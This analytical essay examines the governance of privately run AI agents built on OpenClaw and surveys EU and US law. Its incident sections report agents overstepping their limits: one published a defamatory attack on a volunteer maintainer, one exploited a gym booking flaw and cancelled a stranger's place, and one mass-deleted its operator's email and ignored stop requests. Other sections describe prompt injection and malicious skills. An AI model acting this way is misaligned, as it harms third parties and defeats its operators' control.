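# Governing hobbyist-built AI agents: lessons from amateur radio and homebuilt aircraft

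## What is a hobbyist-built agent, and why compare it with radio and aircraft?

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions through tools and accounts, often over many steps, to reach a goal that someone has set. A chatbot can explain how phone bills work; an agent can log in to the phone company's website, read the balance and report it. Software companies sell agents as hosted services, but since early 2026 large numbers of private people have also run their own, on a home computer or a rented server, for personal use. Such a privately run agent may hold its operator's passwords, send messages in the operator's name and keep working while the operator sleeps. The operator is the person who sets the agent going and answers for it. (The nearest term in the EU's AI Act, "deployer", leaves out anyone who uses an AI system in a personal, non-professional activity.)

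Amateur radio and homebuilt aircraft also let private people operate equipment that can harm others, and US regulators have for decades governed both hobbies with rules written for individuals. The radio rules mostly require the operator to pass an exam, while the aircraft rules mostly restrict the machine, at least until its builder has tested it. Whether either approach could work for agents depends first on which kinds of agents people are running.

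### How OpenClaw works and how it spread

OpenClaw, free software that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025, made privately run agents common. It began as a weekend project for reaching a computer through WhatsApp. Steinberger wrote in OpenClaw's renaming announcement that an early name played on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, until Anthropic's lawyers asked for a change. The project took its present name at the end of January 2026, when it was already spreading fast. According to *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, interest grew quickly after a post on the forum Hacker News, and Mac Mini computers sold out as hobbyists looked for a separate machine to leave running. OpenClaw caught on in China in March. Fudan University's *Interprets the Vision and Governance of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) describes a craze for "raising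 lobsters", named after the project's red mascot.

When Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, the developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Steinberger planned to hand the project to an independent foundation. That foundation, a US non-profit, now looks after the code. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) lists changes to installation, memory, skills and security in version 2.0, which came out in September, so the software is still getting easier for newcomers to start using.

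The core of OpenClaw is the Gateway, a process that runs continuously on the operator's machine and connects chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Signal to a set of tools and an AI model. OpenClaw does not include the model. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts Willison's definition of an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In OpenClaw, the loop starts when a message arrives. The software bundles the message with the operator's standing instructions, notes from earlier sessions and a list of available tools, and sends the bundle to the model. The model returns either a text reply or a structured request to use a tool, for example to open a web page or write a file. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the bundle and sends everything back to the model. The loop repeats until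 the model signals that the task is complete or the run reaches its step limit.

The phone bill example above comes from a setup guide on the programming site freeCodeCamp. The operator only has to send one question over WhatsApp. The agent then opens the carrier's site in a browser, logs in with stored credentials, finds the billing page, and replies with the amount, the due date and a comparison with last month.

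The cycle can start without a message. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documentation, the software runs the agent every 30 minutes by default (every hour with some Anthropic logins), day and night unless the operator sets active hours. The standard prompt directs the model to a short checklist and asks for a fixed code if nothing needs attention, in which case the operator normally sees no message. A separate scheduler, described on OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks* page, runs jobs at set times. A rule that assumed an operator was directing the agent whenever it ran would miss much of what these agents do.

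Operators extend the agent with skills, which are add-ons, usually written by strangers, that give it new abilities. Each skill is a folder containing a text file of instructions and sometimes programs. Pirch and colleagues point out that the model chooses the tool calls at run time, so one skill can lead to different actions depending on the model, the task and whatever else is in the bundle. Many skills come from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public directory, which held more than 40,000 by April 2026. ClawHub shows security scan results before installation, but OpenClaw's maintainers still advise operators to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and to read them first.

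### What the hobbyist builds

The individual supplies the agent's instructions, permissions, accounts and hosting, which is mostly configuring rather than building. The instructions are plain text files, which in the freeCodeCamp guide include a ban on submitting payments without confirmation and an order to stop and ask if a website looks different from usual. The permissions are settings that list which tools the agent may use, which folders it may open and whose messages it may answer. The accounts are the operator's own: a phone number, a mailbox, a calendar, and usually an API key, a code that lets the software use a paid model at the operator's expense. By the guide's figures, heavy use of a mid-priced model cost about $3 to $5 a day, and light use of a cheaper one cost well under $1. An old desktop computer is enough for hosting.

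Permission settings restrict an agent much more strongly than written instructions do. Pirch and colleagues explain that instruction files only steer the model's output, and that text the model reads later can override them. Their account of the mechanism is better than the freeCodeCamp guide's, which presents written prohibitions as hard boundaries. When the settings block a tool, ordinary software enforces the block. This can fail too, as several protections did when the same researchers attacked four OpenClaw-style systems.

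Everything else comes from other people. Volunteers and foundation staff write the framework, strangers write most of the skills, and a model provider, meaning a company or group, supplies the AI model that chooses the agent's actions. Operators can switch providers at will. According to OpenClaw's FAQ, they can also run a model entirely on their own hardware, which requires an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run without the maker's involvement. This has become easy, since the chip company Nvidia offers a package that installs OpenClaw and open-weight models with a single command. An operator who runs a model this way has no model provider that could notice misuse or cut off service.

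The hobbyist assembles and configures an agent, which is much less than the builder of a homebuilt aircraft does and closer to what a radio amateur does who buys a transmitter and puts up an antenna. According to OpenClaw's documentation, setup takes five minutes for someone who has an API key. By the freeCodeCamp guide's estimate, getting the software running is about 20% of the work and securing it is the other 80%, but an operator can skip securing it and still have a working agent.

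### A long tail that nobody has counted

A long tail is the many small members of a distribution that follow a few large ones. Among agent operators, the large ones are companies with lawyers, security staff and compliance departments, and the tail is made up of individuals who run one agent or a handful. One man in the Fudan University article has an agent that reads user feedback every night, rewrites his website's code and publishes the changes. A doctoral student uses another to order laboratory supplies and plan the breeding of mice. Neither has a compliance department, and according to the foundation, many users had never written code before OpenClaw.

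The number of such operators is very uncertain. *ASTELD*, a classification of agent software (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), gives the fullest set of figures. It reports more than 3 million monthly users and more than 500,000 running copies in over 80 countries in April 2026. These figures were compiled from other people's trackers, and they seem inconsistent. They imply about six users per copy, which is a lot for a personal assistant, although teams can share one. The paper also reports about 500,000 copies reachable from the open internet, the same as its figure for all running copies. Both figures probably come from internet scans, which would miss any agent behind a home router.

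In July the OpenClaw Foundation wrote of "4.5 million new claws being born every week", without explaining how it counted them. That would be nearly 20 million new agents a month, more than six times the April figure for all monthly users. The figure is more likely based on downloads. The Fudan article put downloads at 1.5 million a week in March, and automated systems that test software may download the same package repeatedly. OpenClaw's maintainers exclude such systems from their statistics because they would outnumber real operators "by orders of magnitude".

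The maintainers cannot tell either, because they chose not to track people. The daily check for updates carries no identifier, so a hundred checks may come from a hundred machines or from one machine over a hundred days. The maintainers have designed an anonymous counter, but according to OpenClaw's telemetry page it is not on in production, and it would count installations rather than people.

Press coverage has instead cited stars, which are bookmarks that registered users of GitHub, the site where developers publish code, add to a project with one click. OpenClaw had over 100,000 stars at the end of January, passed 250,000 in early March and reached 360,000 by late April. Stars measure attention among GitHub users. People can star software without installing it, their stars remain after they stop using it, and operators without a GitHub account are not counted. Li and colleagues compare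 OpenClaw with LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents. LangGraph had about 30,000 stars and 400 companies using it in production, while OpenClaw had twelve times as many stars but no customer among the 500 largest US firms. A fair estimate for spring 2026 is between a few hundred thousand and a few million operators, and no later figure is better founded. The committed core is smaller. Nearly 30,000 people signed up for the project's 34 meetings in its first five months of events.

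### The two hobbies

Amateur radio is the non-commercial use of certain radio frequencies for experiment, training and conversation. A badly adjusted or malicious transmitter can drown out other people's signals, including emergency communications, and its signals can cross borders. Congress first required licences in 1912. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) now grants them only to people who have passed an examination, and harder examinations give access to more frequencies. Every amateur station must transmit a call sign, its unique public identifier, and every transmission has a control operator, the licensed person responsible for it. Within those limits, amateurs are largely free to build and modify their equipment.

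Homebuilt aircraft are aeroplanes, and some helicopters and gliders, that people make from plans or kits. Their legal category, "experimental amateur-built", covers aircraft that individuals have mostly built themselves for their own education or recreation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not hold them to the design standards for factory-made aircraft. Instead, it attaches operating limitations to each aircraft's certificate, restricting where, how and with whom it may fly. During Phase I, its first stage of flying, the aircraft may fly only for testing and in an assigned area. The pilot also needs a licence, but the system is distinctive for how it treats an unproven aircraft.

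### Four instruments

Across the two hobbies, governance relies on four instruments. One is licensing, in which the state tests a person before first use and can later withdraw permission. Another is restricting the operation, whoever the operator is, by limiting power, frequency, area or passengers. For an agent, the equivalents might be limits on its spending or on which accounts it can access.

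Clubs do some of the policing in amateur radio and homebuilt aircraft. The American Radio Relay League and the Experimental Aircraft Association teach beginners, and volunteers check one another's work and complain about bad conduct, at little cost to the state. OpenClaw users have meetings and chat groups too, but so far they use them for sharing rather than discipline.

The last instrument is the incident record, a systematic collection of failures detailed enough to find their causes and, when combined with data on usage, to calculate failure rates. Accident investigators have kept one for homebuilt aircraft for decades. For agents, the usage data is missing, and the rate depends heavily on it. A thousand reported failures among 300,000 operators would be ten times the rate of the same number among 3 million.

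### Grounds for the comparison, and its weak points

Hobbyist-built agents resemble amateur radio and homebuilt aircraft more in their situation than in their technology. In each case, private individuals have powerful equipment that may hurt people who had no say in the matter. Willison recounted that in February an OpenClaw agent published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had turned down its contribution to a software project. In each case, experimenting also has a value that a ban would destroy. OpenClaw itself was one person's weekend project. Both hobbies have settled who is responsible, which is still an open question for agents. On the amateur bands, it is the control operator. Jiang Tianjiao, a governance researcher at Fudan University, observes that if an agent caused an international dispute, nobody could yet say whether the model's developer, the agent's developer,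 the platform, the user or a government was responsible.

The comparison has several weak points. Radio signals can be traced and aircraft need somewhere to land, but anyone can copy an agent in minutes and run it from another country without showing who owns it. An agent's operator may be asleep while it runs, whereas a pilot is on board and shares the passengers' danger. A model provider can change the model after the operator has finished testing, but an engine maker can't change an engine that is already installed. A stranger can redirect an agent with instructions hidden in an email or a web page. Studying for a radio licence usually takes days or weeks, while setting up OpenClaw takes five minutes, so requiring an exam would make the hobby much harder to enter than it is now. Finally, a person usually makes the decisions when operating a radio or flying an aircraft, while the model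 chooses each step an agent takes.

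## What has gone wrong with agents run by individuals?

Three failures of privately run agents, all running on OpenClaw, became widely known in 2026. One agent published an article attacking a volunteer programmer, a second removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list, and a third deleted its operator's email. The article can be traced through public timestamps, but the evidence for the other two cases is mostly the operators' own accounts and screenshots.

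### The MJ Rathbun case

Scott Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the Python programming language, and review code that outsiders propose. The library has about 130 million downloads a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts about the case, Shambaugh explains that AI tools had brought a surge of poor contributions. The project therefore required a human who understood the change to take responsibility for each new piece of code.

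In February 2026 a GitHub account called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement. Willison thought the code was clearly AI-generated and noticed that the account's profile was full of crab and lobster emoji, a habit among OpenClaw users. Shambaugh closed the request. The task was labelled "Good first issue", and Shambaugh wrote in a second post that he had prepared it for beginners. He had spent longer describing the problem and measuring the possible gain than he would have spent fixing it. The maintainers later concluded that the improvement was too fragile to be worthwhile, so a human's version would have failed too.

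The agent replied with a link to an article of about 1,100 words on its blog, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". In the article, the agent accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. It used his record of contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, drew on personal information from elsewhere on the web, and presented invented details as fact. In another post, it listed "fight back" among the lessons from the episode. It later published an apology, left the article up and kept submitting code to other projects.

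The article persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog. This is one person's impression, and he was the article's target, but it is consistent with how people usually read such articles, without knowing the background. The news site Ars Technica then ran a story containing quotations that Shambaugh had never written. It admitted that an AI tool had produced them.

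Nobody knew who ran the agent. Shambaugh asked the owner to come forward, anonymously if necessary, and suggested proving ownership by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract the account's activity from GitHub. In a third post, Shambaugh reported that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The article appeared eight hours into that stretch. People don't work like that, so the log is good evidence that software was running the account, but it can't show what the operator had told the software to do.

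The operator came forward about six days after the article, still anonymously. According to the account Shambaugh published in his fourth post, the agent was a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

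The operator gave the agent broad instructions to find bugs in scientific projects, fix them and submit the fixes. The agent was also told to schedule its own reminders to check for replies and answer them, and to keep a blog that the operator could read instead of receiving messages. The operator supervised it through messages of five to ten words. When the agent mentioned a comment on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the article or reading it before publication, and said they had responded to the complaints only by telling the agent to act more professionally. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six more days.

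The operator also published the agent's "soul document", the text file in which OpenClaw stores an agent's personality. The file called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down when it was right, to call things out and to champion free speech. It also told the agent not to be an asshole or leak private information, and allowed everything else. It did not order retaliation, and Shambaugh found none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. Like OpenClaw's default version, the file invited the agent to edit it, so the agent may have written some of the lines itself. The operator claimed not to know when two of the most combative lines appeared.

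Public records establish the contribution, the refusal, the article, the apology and their timing. The rest depends on the operator's word, including the choice of models and the claims that supervision was light and that the agent was not told to attack. There is some support for the operator's copy of the soul document, because the agent's blog carried a matching version without the last few lines. But the operator could post to that blog, so the two copies are not independent. Nobody but the operator has seen the messages between operator and agent.

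Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the article without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an agent. To support the first explanation, he noted that the agent produced two researched posts of about a thousand words each faster than a person could have. The operator's statement, with its misspellings and wandering argument, also read differently from the agent's prose. The evidence against this explanation is that the operator was anonymous, was slow to appear and could have sent instructions at any point in the 59 hours. A cryptocurrency named after the agent also appeared within two hours of the story going viral, although Shambaugh suspected that unconnected opportunists had created it.

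These odds seem reasonable, though the evidence about speed and style shows that a model wrote the text and gives little indication of whether someone asked for it. Even if the operator's version is true, a person gave an agent a combative character and a place to publish, told it not to ask before replying, and didn't read what it wrote. The account stopped posting soon after Shambaugh asked for a shutdown, possibly because of the request.

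### The gym booking

Andrew Bird, who runs an AI document company in Melbourne, used an OpenClaw agent to manage his email, calendar and restaurant bookings. In April 2026 he asked it to book places in a pilates class that was often full. According to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a reprint of a BBC report, the agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It bypassed the booking system's limits and reserved classes months further ahead than the gym allowed.

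Bird then asked whether the agent could move him up the waiting list for another class. The booking software did not check that the user cancelling a reservation was the person who had made it. The agent tested this by cancelling the place of the first customer on the list, who has not been identified, and Bird moved from fourth to third. He asked the agent to restore the customer's place, but it could not. He then had it write and send a report on the flaw. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* says the report went to the software supplier, while the BBC says it went to the gym's owners.

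Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) raises the question of how Bird could have been more careful, given that he only wanted a gym class. That is a fair question about his first request, but his second concerned moving up a waiting list, which requires somebody ahead to drop out or lose their place. Bird says he never intended to cancel anyone's reservation, and he may only have been asking whether it was possible. The agent treated his question as a task and tested the answer by cancelling a real customer's reservation, which it had no way to undo.

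The evidence is thinner than the coverage suggests. ABC News, which broke the story on 10 August, had Bird's account and images of his conversation with the agent. Bird has since deleted his own blog post about it and declined to speak to the BBC. Neither Anthropic nor the maker of the booking software answered Engadget. Because Bird sells AI products, many readers suspected he was seeking publicity. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, issued a notice on 11 August, but it took its facts from the ABC report and did not confirm them independently (ASD, 2026). The story is still plausible, because it would require only a common kind of flaw and a few ordinary requests to a website.

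### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, works to make AI systems behave as people intend. Her own OpenClaw agent, which ran on a Mac mini and was not a Meta test, deleted her email. She had asked it to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

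Yue had tried the same routine for weeks on a small practice inbox, and it had worked. Her real inbox was much larger. When a conversation grows too long for the model to take in at once, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. According to Yue, the summary left out her order to wait. The agent then began deleting messages in bulk. Willison described a screenshot in which the agent was preparing to delete everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. Yue messaged it from her phone to ask what it was doing and then told it to stop, but this had no effect. She ran to the Mac mini and shut down the processes.

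Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, all of them Yue's. She called it a "rookie mistake" and blamed overconfidence after the weeks of successful practice. She had removed the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but was not sure she had found them all. The agent apologised and reported that it had saved her rule to its memory. A saved rule is harder to lose than a chat message because the software reloads it in later sessions, but it is still only text, which the model may not follow. A permission setting that let the agent read email but not delete it would have prevented the deletions no matter how many compactions occurred.

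According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*, readers told Yue that OpenClaw itself recognises a plain "stop" message. If they were right, a specialist in AI safety did not know the command for stopping the program she was running.

### Attacks by outsiders, and how many operators are open to them

No outsider interfered with the agent in these three cases, but security researchers worry at least as much about cases where someone does. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) carries a warning that OpenClaw combines access to private data, the ability to communicate externally and exposure to untrusted content. An agent with all three can read instructions that a stranger has hidden in an email and send the operator's data to that stranger. Yue Xiao, a computer scientist at the College of William & Mary, says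 in the same article that stealing personal data this way is relatively easy. Steinberger responded in February that the tool was "simply not done yet".

Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy* describes two more weaknesses. OpenClaw stored access keys without encrypting them, so any other program on the same computer could read them. Installing a skill also adds a stranger's instructions, and sometimes a stranger's programs, to an agent that already holds passwords.

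It is hard to say how many operators these weaknesses affect. Li and colleagues give a doubtful second-hand figure of about 500,000 copies reachable from the open internet in April 2026. Even a sound scan would count only addresses that respond in a recognisable way. Some of those would require a password, and some would belong to companies or to researchers who set up decoys. The figure is therefore at best a rough ceiling on how many agents a stranger could try to reach directly, and it does not show how many strangers have succeeded.

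Keeping an agent off the public internet also removes only some of the risk, because an agent that no scan can find still reads its operator's email and runs the skills its operator installs. The number of people who installed a malicious skill would be more useful than the number of malicious entries in ClawHub. One attacker can upload the same program under a hundred names that nobody downloads, while a single popular skill that becomes malicious could reach thousands of operators.

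### Causes, and which of them training could reach

Most of the cases have more than one cause. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio told Information Age that the gym incident required a goal set by the user, an agent free to pursue it and a booking system with broken checks. If any one of these had been missing, the other customer would have kept their place.

Careless permissions contributed to nearly every incident described here. Yue's agent could delete email even though its job was to make suggestions. MJ Rathbun could publish under its own name without anybody's approval. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* cites a Bloomberg report about another user, Chris Boyd, whose agent sent more than 500 unsolicited messages after he gave it access to iMessage. Training could address this cause most easily. A short course could teach people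 to grant read-only access first, to require approval before anything leaves the machine, and to learn the stop command. Yue's case suggests that such a course might not be enough, since she knew far more about AI than any course for hobbyists would teach. She lacked practice with this particular program, and perhaps trusted it too much because it had done well on easy material.

Ambiguous goals explain part of the gym case and part of MJ Rathbun. A request to be moved up a waiting list omits the condition that any person would take for granted, and "you respond, dont ask me" gives the agent almost no guidance. ASD describes the result as specification gaming, in which an agent meets the literal objective in a way its user would have rejected. Training could help people notice requests that can only succeed at someone else's expense, but it couldn't teach them to list every forbidden shortcut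 in advance, which was Engadget's point. More practically, ASD advises individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to review and approve what an agent does, especially where other people's services are involved.

Misconduct by the model itself is harder for an operator to prevent. Nobody told Bird's agent to exploit a security flaw, and nobody told MJ Rathbun to attack Shambaugh, if its operator is telling the truth. An operator can choose a better-behaved model or insist on approving each step, but can't retrain the model. Steinberger told Information Age that the latest models from the leading laboratories usually refuse to do such things. That is only mildly reassuring, because the model in the gym case reportedly came from one of those laboratories. Model providers are mostly responsible for this kind of misconduct, however much responsibility the law assigns to operators.

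Operators can learn to protect against some attacks by hostile third parties. They can avoid unknown skills and keep an agent that reads strangers' messages away from passwords and payments. But they can't spot an instruction hidden in a web page that the agent reads while they aren't watching.

Training cannot prevent deliberate misuse, since it would only make a malicious operator more competent. None of the three cases is clearly deliberate misuse, though Shambaugh's 20% estimate leaves open the possibility that MJ Rathbun's was. He worried more that one person with a hundred agents could do to thousands of people what happened to him. MJ Rathbun's operator stayed anonymous and spread the work over several model providers, apparently without much effort, and someone with worse intentions could do the same.

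The deleted inbox does not fit neatly under any of these headings. Its immediate cause was a fault in how the software shortened its own records, and it belongs with careless permissions only because tighter permissions would have made that fault harmless.

### What news coverage leaves out

These cases are not a random sample, because reporters and bloggers selected them. Yue's story spread because of her job title. Shambaugh understood what had attacked him, could spend hours that same day writing a reply, and had a blog to publish it on. He called himself a uniquely well-prepared target. The customer who lost a place at the gym has never spoken publicly and may not know what happened. For each victim who can recognise an agent's work, several others probably blame a glitch or a rude stranger.

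Timing also affects which incidents become widely known. The gym incident happened in April but became news in August. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) notes that AI companies were then disclosing a run of more serious incidents of their own. In a quieter month, reporters might not have picked up the story from a deleted blog. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the entry for Yue's inbox, dates from 18 June, almost four months after the event, and relies on a single press report. Because the database works from the news, its coverage depends on what reporters choose to cover.

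Coverage probably distorts the apparent mix of causes too. An agent that insults someone or breaks into a gym makes a good story, and Engadget suspected that some such stories serve as marketing because they make the technology look powerful. A skill that quietly copies passwords goes unreported unless somebody finds it, so attacks by outsiders may be much more common than their absence from the three famous cases suggests. Some misconduct attributed to agents may also be the work of humans. Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that humans posing as agents produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for agents.

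The news also leaves out the agents that worked, and the number of operators is very uncertain. A handful of bad episodes in a year could therefore mean that failures are very rare or that hardly anyone reports them. The cases are good evidence of how privately run agents fail, but they are almost no help in estimating the failure rate.

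## What does the law now ask of someone who runs their own agent?

A private operator has few legal duties before an agent does damage. If it does, the ordinary law of fault applies, at least in principle. The EU has detailed rules for AI, but most of the duties they impose don't apply to private users. US judges are applying statutes and doctrines that predate agents, and China has published a policy on agents, though commentators disagree about how to classify it.

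### The EU's exclusion for personal use

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on "providers", who develop an AI system or model and release it under their own name, and on "deployers", who use one. Article 3 leaves personal, non-professional use out of the definition of a deployer, and Article 2(10) exempts individuals from deployers' duties when their activity is "purely" of that kind. The exclusion covers a person whose agent sorts their own mail, but it doesn't cover their use of the same agent to answer customers of their weekend business. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices treat any activity that regularly earns a person money as professional.

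The exclusion removes less than it seems to, because the Act imposes few duties on people who deploy ordinary agents. The most relevant duty, in Article 50, applies to deployers who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest. They must disclose that the text is AI-generated unless a person has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility. If MJ Rathbun's operator had lived in the EU, this duty might have applied to the article about Shambaugh, but an unpaid "social experiment" probably counts as personal activity and so falls under the exclusion.

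EU data protection law has a similar exemption for personal or household activity, but judges have read it narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption did not cover a woman who had posted details about fellow church volunteers on a public web page. An operator whose agent posts a stranger's personal information could therefore break data protection law while having no obligations under the AI Act.

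Providers keep their duties even when their customers use the product privately. The provider of a general-purpose model, the kind an OpenClaw agent relies on, must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them for large-scale risks, reduce those risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Providers of systems that deal directly with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with a machine. Much heavier rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those for screening job applicants. None of these rules requires a provider to supervise one person's agent.

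A hobbyist who publishes a modified agent is harder to classify. Suppose a woman in Lyon adapts OpenClaw to buy second-hand furniture. She rewrites its instructions, adds a skill that haggles with sellers by message, and puts the package on GitHub under her own name, free of charge. Article 2(10) exempts her as a user, but it excludes only deployers' obligations, and by publishing the package she may have become a provider.

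Under the Act, a provider can be someone who places a system on the market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. A hobbyist's free upload probably doesn't count. But a person can also become a provider by "putting into service" a system, which includes supplying it directly to a deployer for first use, and that definition doesn't mention commerce. The hobbyist could argue that people who download her agent for private use aren't deployers, but the text doesn't settle the point.

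If she is a provider, she is still exempt from most of the Act, because Article 2(12) excludes free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to Article 50. Article 50 applies because her agent writes to strangers, so she would have to make sure sellers know they are dealing with software. Using ordinary software to add a label to every message would be more reliable than telling the agent to identify itself in its instruction file.

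Small changes would alter her position. If she charged a subscription, she would be acting commercially and would probably lose the open-source exemption. If she advertised the agent for sorting job applications, she would take on the high-risk duties, including risk management, record-keeping and a formal assessment before release. Retraining an open-weight model would matter less. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a person who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For any large model, that is far beyond a hobbyist's budget.

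The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products released after 9 December 2026, will offer little help to a stranger harmed by a privately run agent. It treats software as a product and allows individuals to claim for the destruction of private data, which would include a deleted inbox. But it exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, and someone who merely runs an agent is not its manufacturer. The stranger would usually have to sue the operator under national rules on fault.

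### Who "accesses" a website when an agent visits it?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the authorisation one has. It also lets some victims sue. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had to decide whose access counts when an agent does the browsing.

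Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant. The case depended on how the Assistant works, which the law firm note *Tool or Intruder* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) explains. When a customer asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate. Only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise such agents, and Perplexity declined to send an identifying label that would have let Amazon block them.

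Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and its Californian equivalent. In March 2026, a district court issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge found that Perplexity probably lacked authorisation because Amazon had not given it, regardless of what the account holders had allowed.

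The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August 2026 without deciding whether the access was authorised. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes a passage describing the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity was a legal person, but its servers had never accessed Amazon's, so the person who accessed Amazon was the customer, using the Assistant as a tool.

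An earlier Ninth Circuit decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), supported the opposite conclusion. It held a company liable for accessing Facebook on behalf of consenting users. Ropes & Gray point out that the judges in that case focused on authorisation and assumed access without much analysis, so the new panel could treat access as an open question. The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's theory could criminalise simply using an AI browser.

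On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case continues in the district court.

According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the judges did not decide whether Perplexity had acted without authorisation, whether Amazon had met the CFAA's $5,000 loss requirement, or whether a developer with more control over its agent might itself be "accessing" a site. They also left open tort claims, which are civil claims for wrongs such as negligence. Because the appeal was over a preliminary injunction, the court ruled only on Amazon's chances of winning, based on the evidence so far.

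The ruling favored Perplexity, but its reasoning could expose someone running OpenClaw at home to legal claims. Their software contacts websites from their own machine, while the model provider's servers receive information and return instructions, much as Perplexity's did. By analogy, the operator accesses the site and the model provider does not. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, asks what the ruling means for users if Perplexity isn't liable, and whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against them. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service, so an operator whose agent ignores a ban on agents could lose an account or face a contract claim.

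Ropes & Gray warn that courts may judge an agent differently if it contacts a site directly, as one on a rented server does, instead of through the user's device. That warning is mainly for companies that host agents for customers. A hobbyist who rents a server and controls everything on it still seems to be the one accessing the site.

Accessing a computer is a crime under the CFAA only if the access is intentional and unauthorised, and intent is hard to show when a model chose the steps. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) discusses this problem for AI companies whose agents broke into other firms' systems during tests. The general view was that prosecutors would struggle, partly because no human had decided to break in.

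Andrew Bird's gym booking would raise the same difficulty in California. Bird would be the person who accessed the booking system, but he says he never meant to cancel anyone's place, and the software had no check for the agent to bypass. An operator who tells an agent to get into someone else's system is in a much worse legal position, even if the damage is accidental. An appeals court held that Robert Morris, whose self-spreading program disabled part of the early internet in 1988, was guilty under the CFAA because he intended the access, even though he had not intended the damage.

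### Negligence and defamation

Hacking law covers few of the harms that agents have caused, so most victims in the United States would have to rely on state tort law. A person suing for negligence must show that the operator owed them a duty of care, acted less carefully than a reasonable person would have, and so caused a loss that the law compensates.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that judges often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. An operator therefore can't blame the agent as if it were a disobedient employee. But the rule that makes employers liable for an employee's careless work, even if they did nothing wrong themselves, doesn't apply to software, so the victim has to prove that the operator was careless.

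Carelessness might be fairly easy to prove when an agent runs unsupervised. MJ Rathbun's operator says they did not read the article before it appeared. A jury could compare that with published advice, such as the Australian Signals Directorate's recommendation to review and approve what an agent does. Publicity should also raise the standard over time, since an operator in late 2026 would struggle to argue that such an incident was unforeseeable.

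The kind of loss involved is the greater obstacle. US courts readily compensate injuries and damaged property, but they usually refuse negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss, and they restrict claims for distress. The gym customer lost a place on a waiting list, which is worth almost nothing in court. Negligence law was built around accidents such as aircraft crashes, but people harmed by agents mostly lose time, money, data or reputation.

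Defamation law does protect reputation, but the victim must show that someone published a false statement of fact about them with the required degree of fault. Much of the article about Shambaugh, including the claims that he was prejudiced and insecure, was opinion, which US law generally protects. The invented details presented as fact would be a better basis for a claim if they damaged his reputation.

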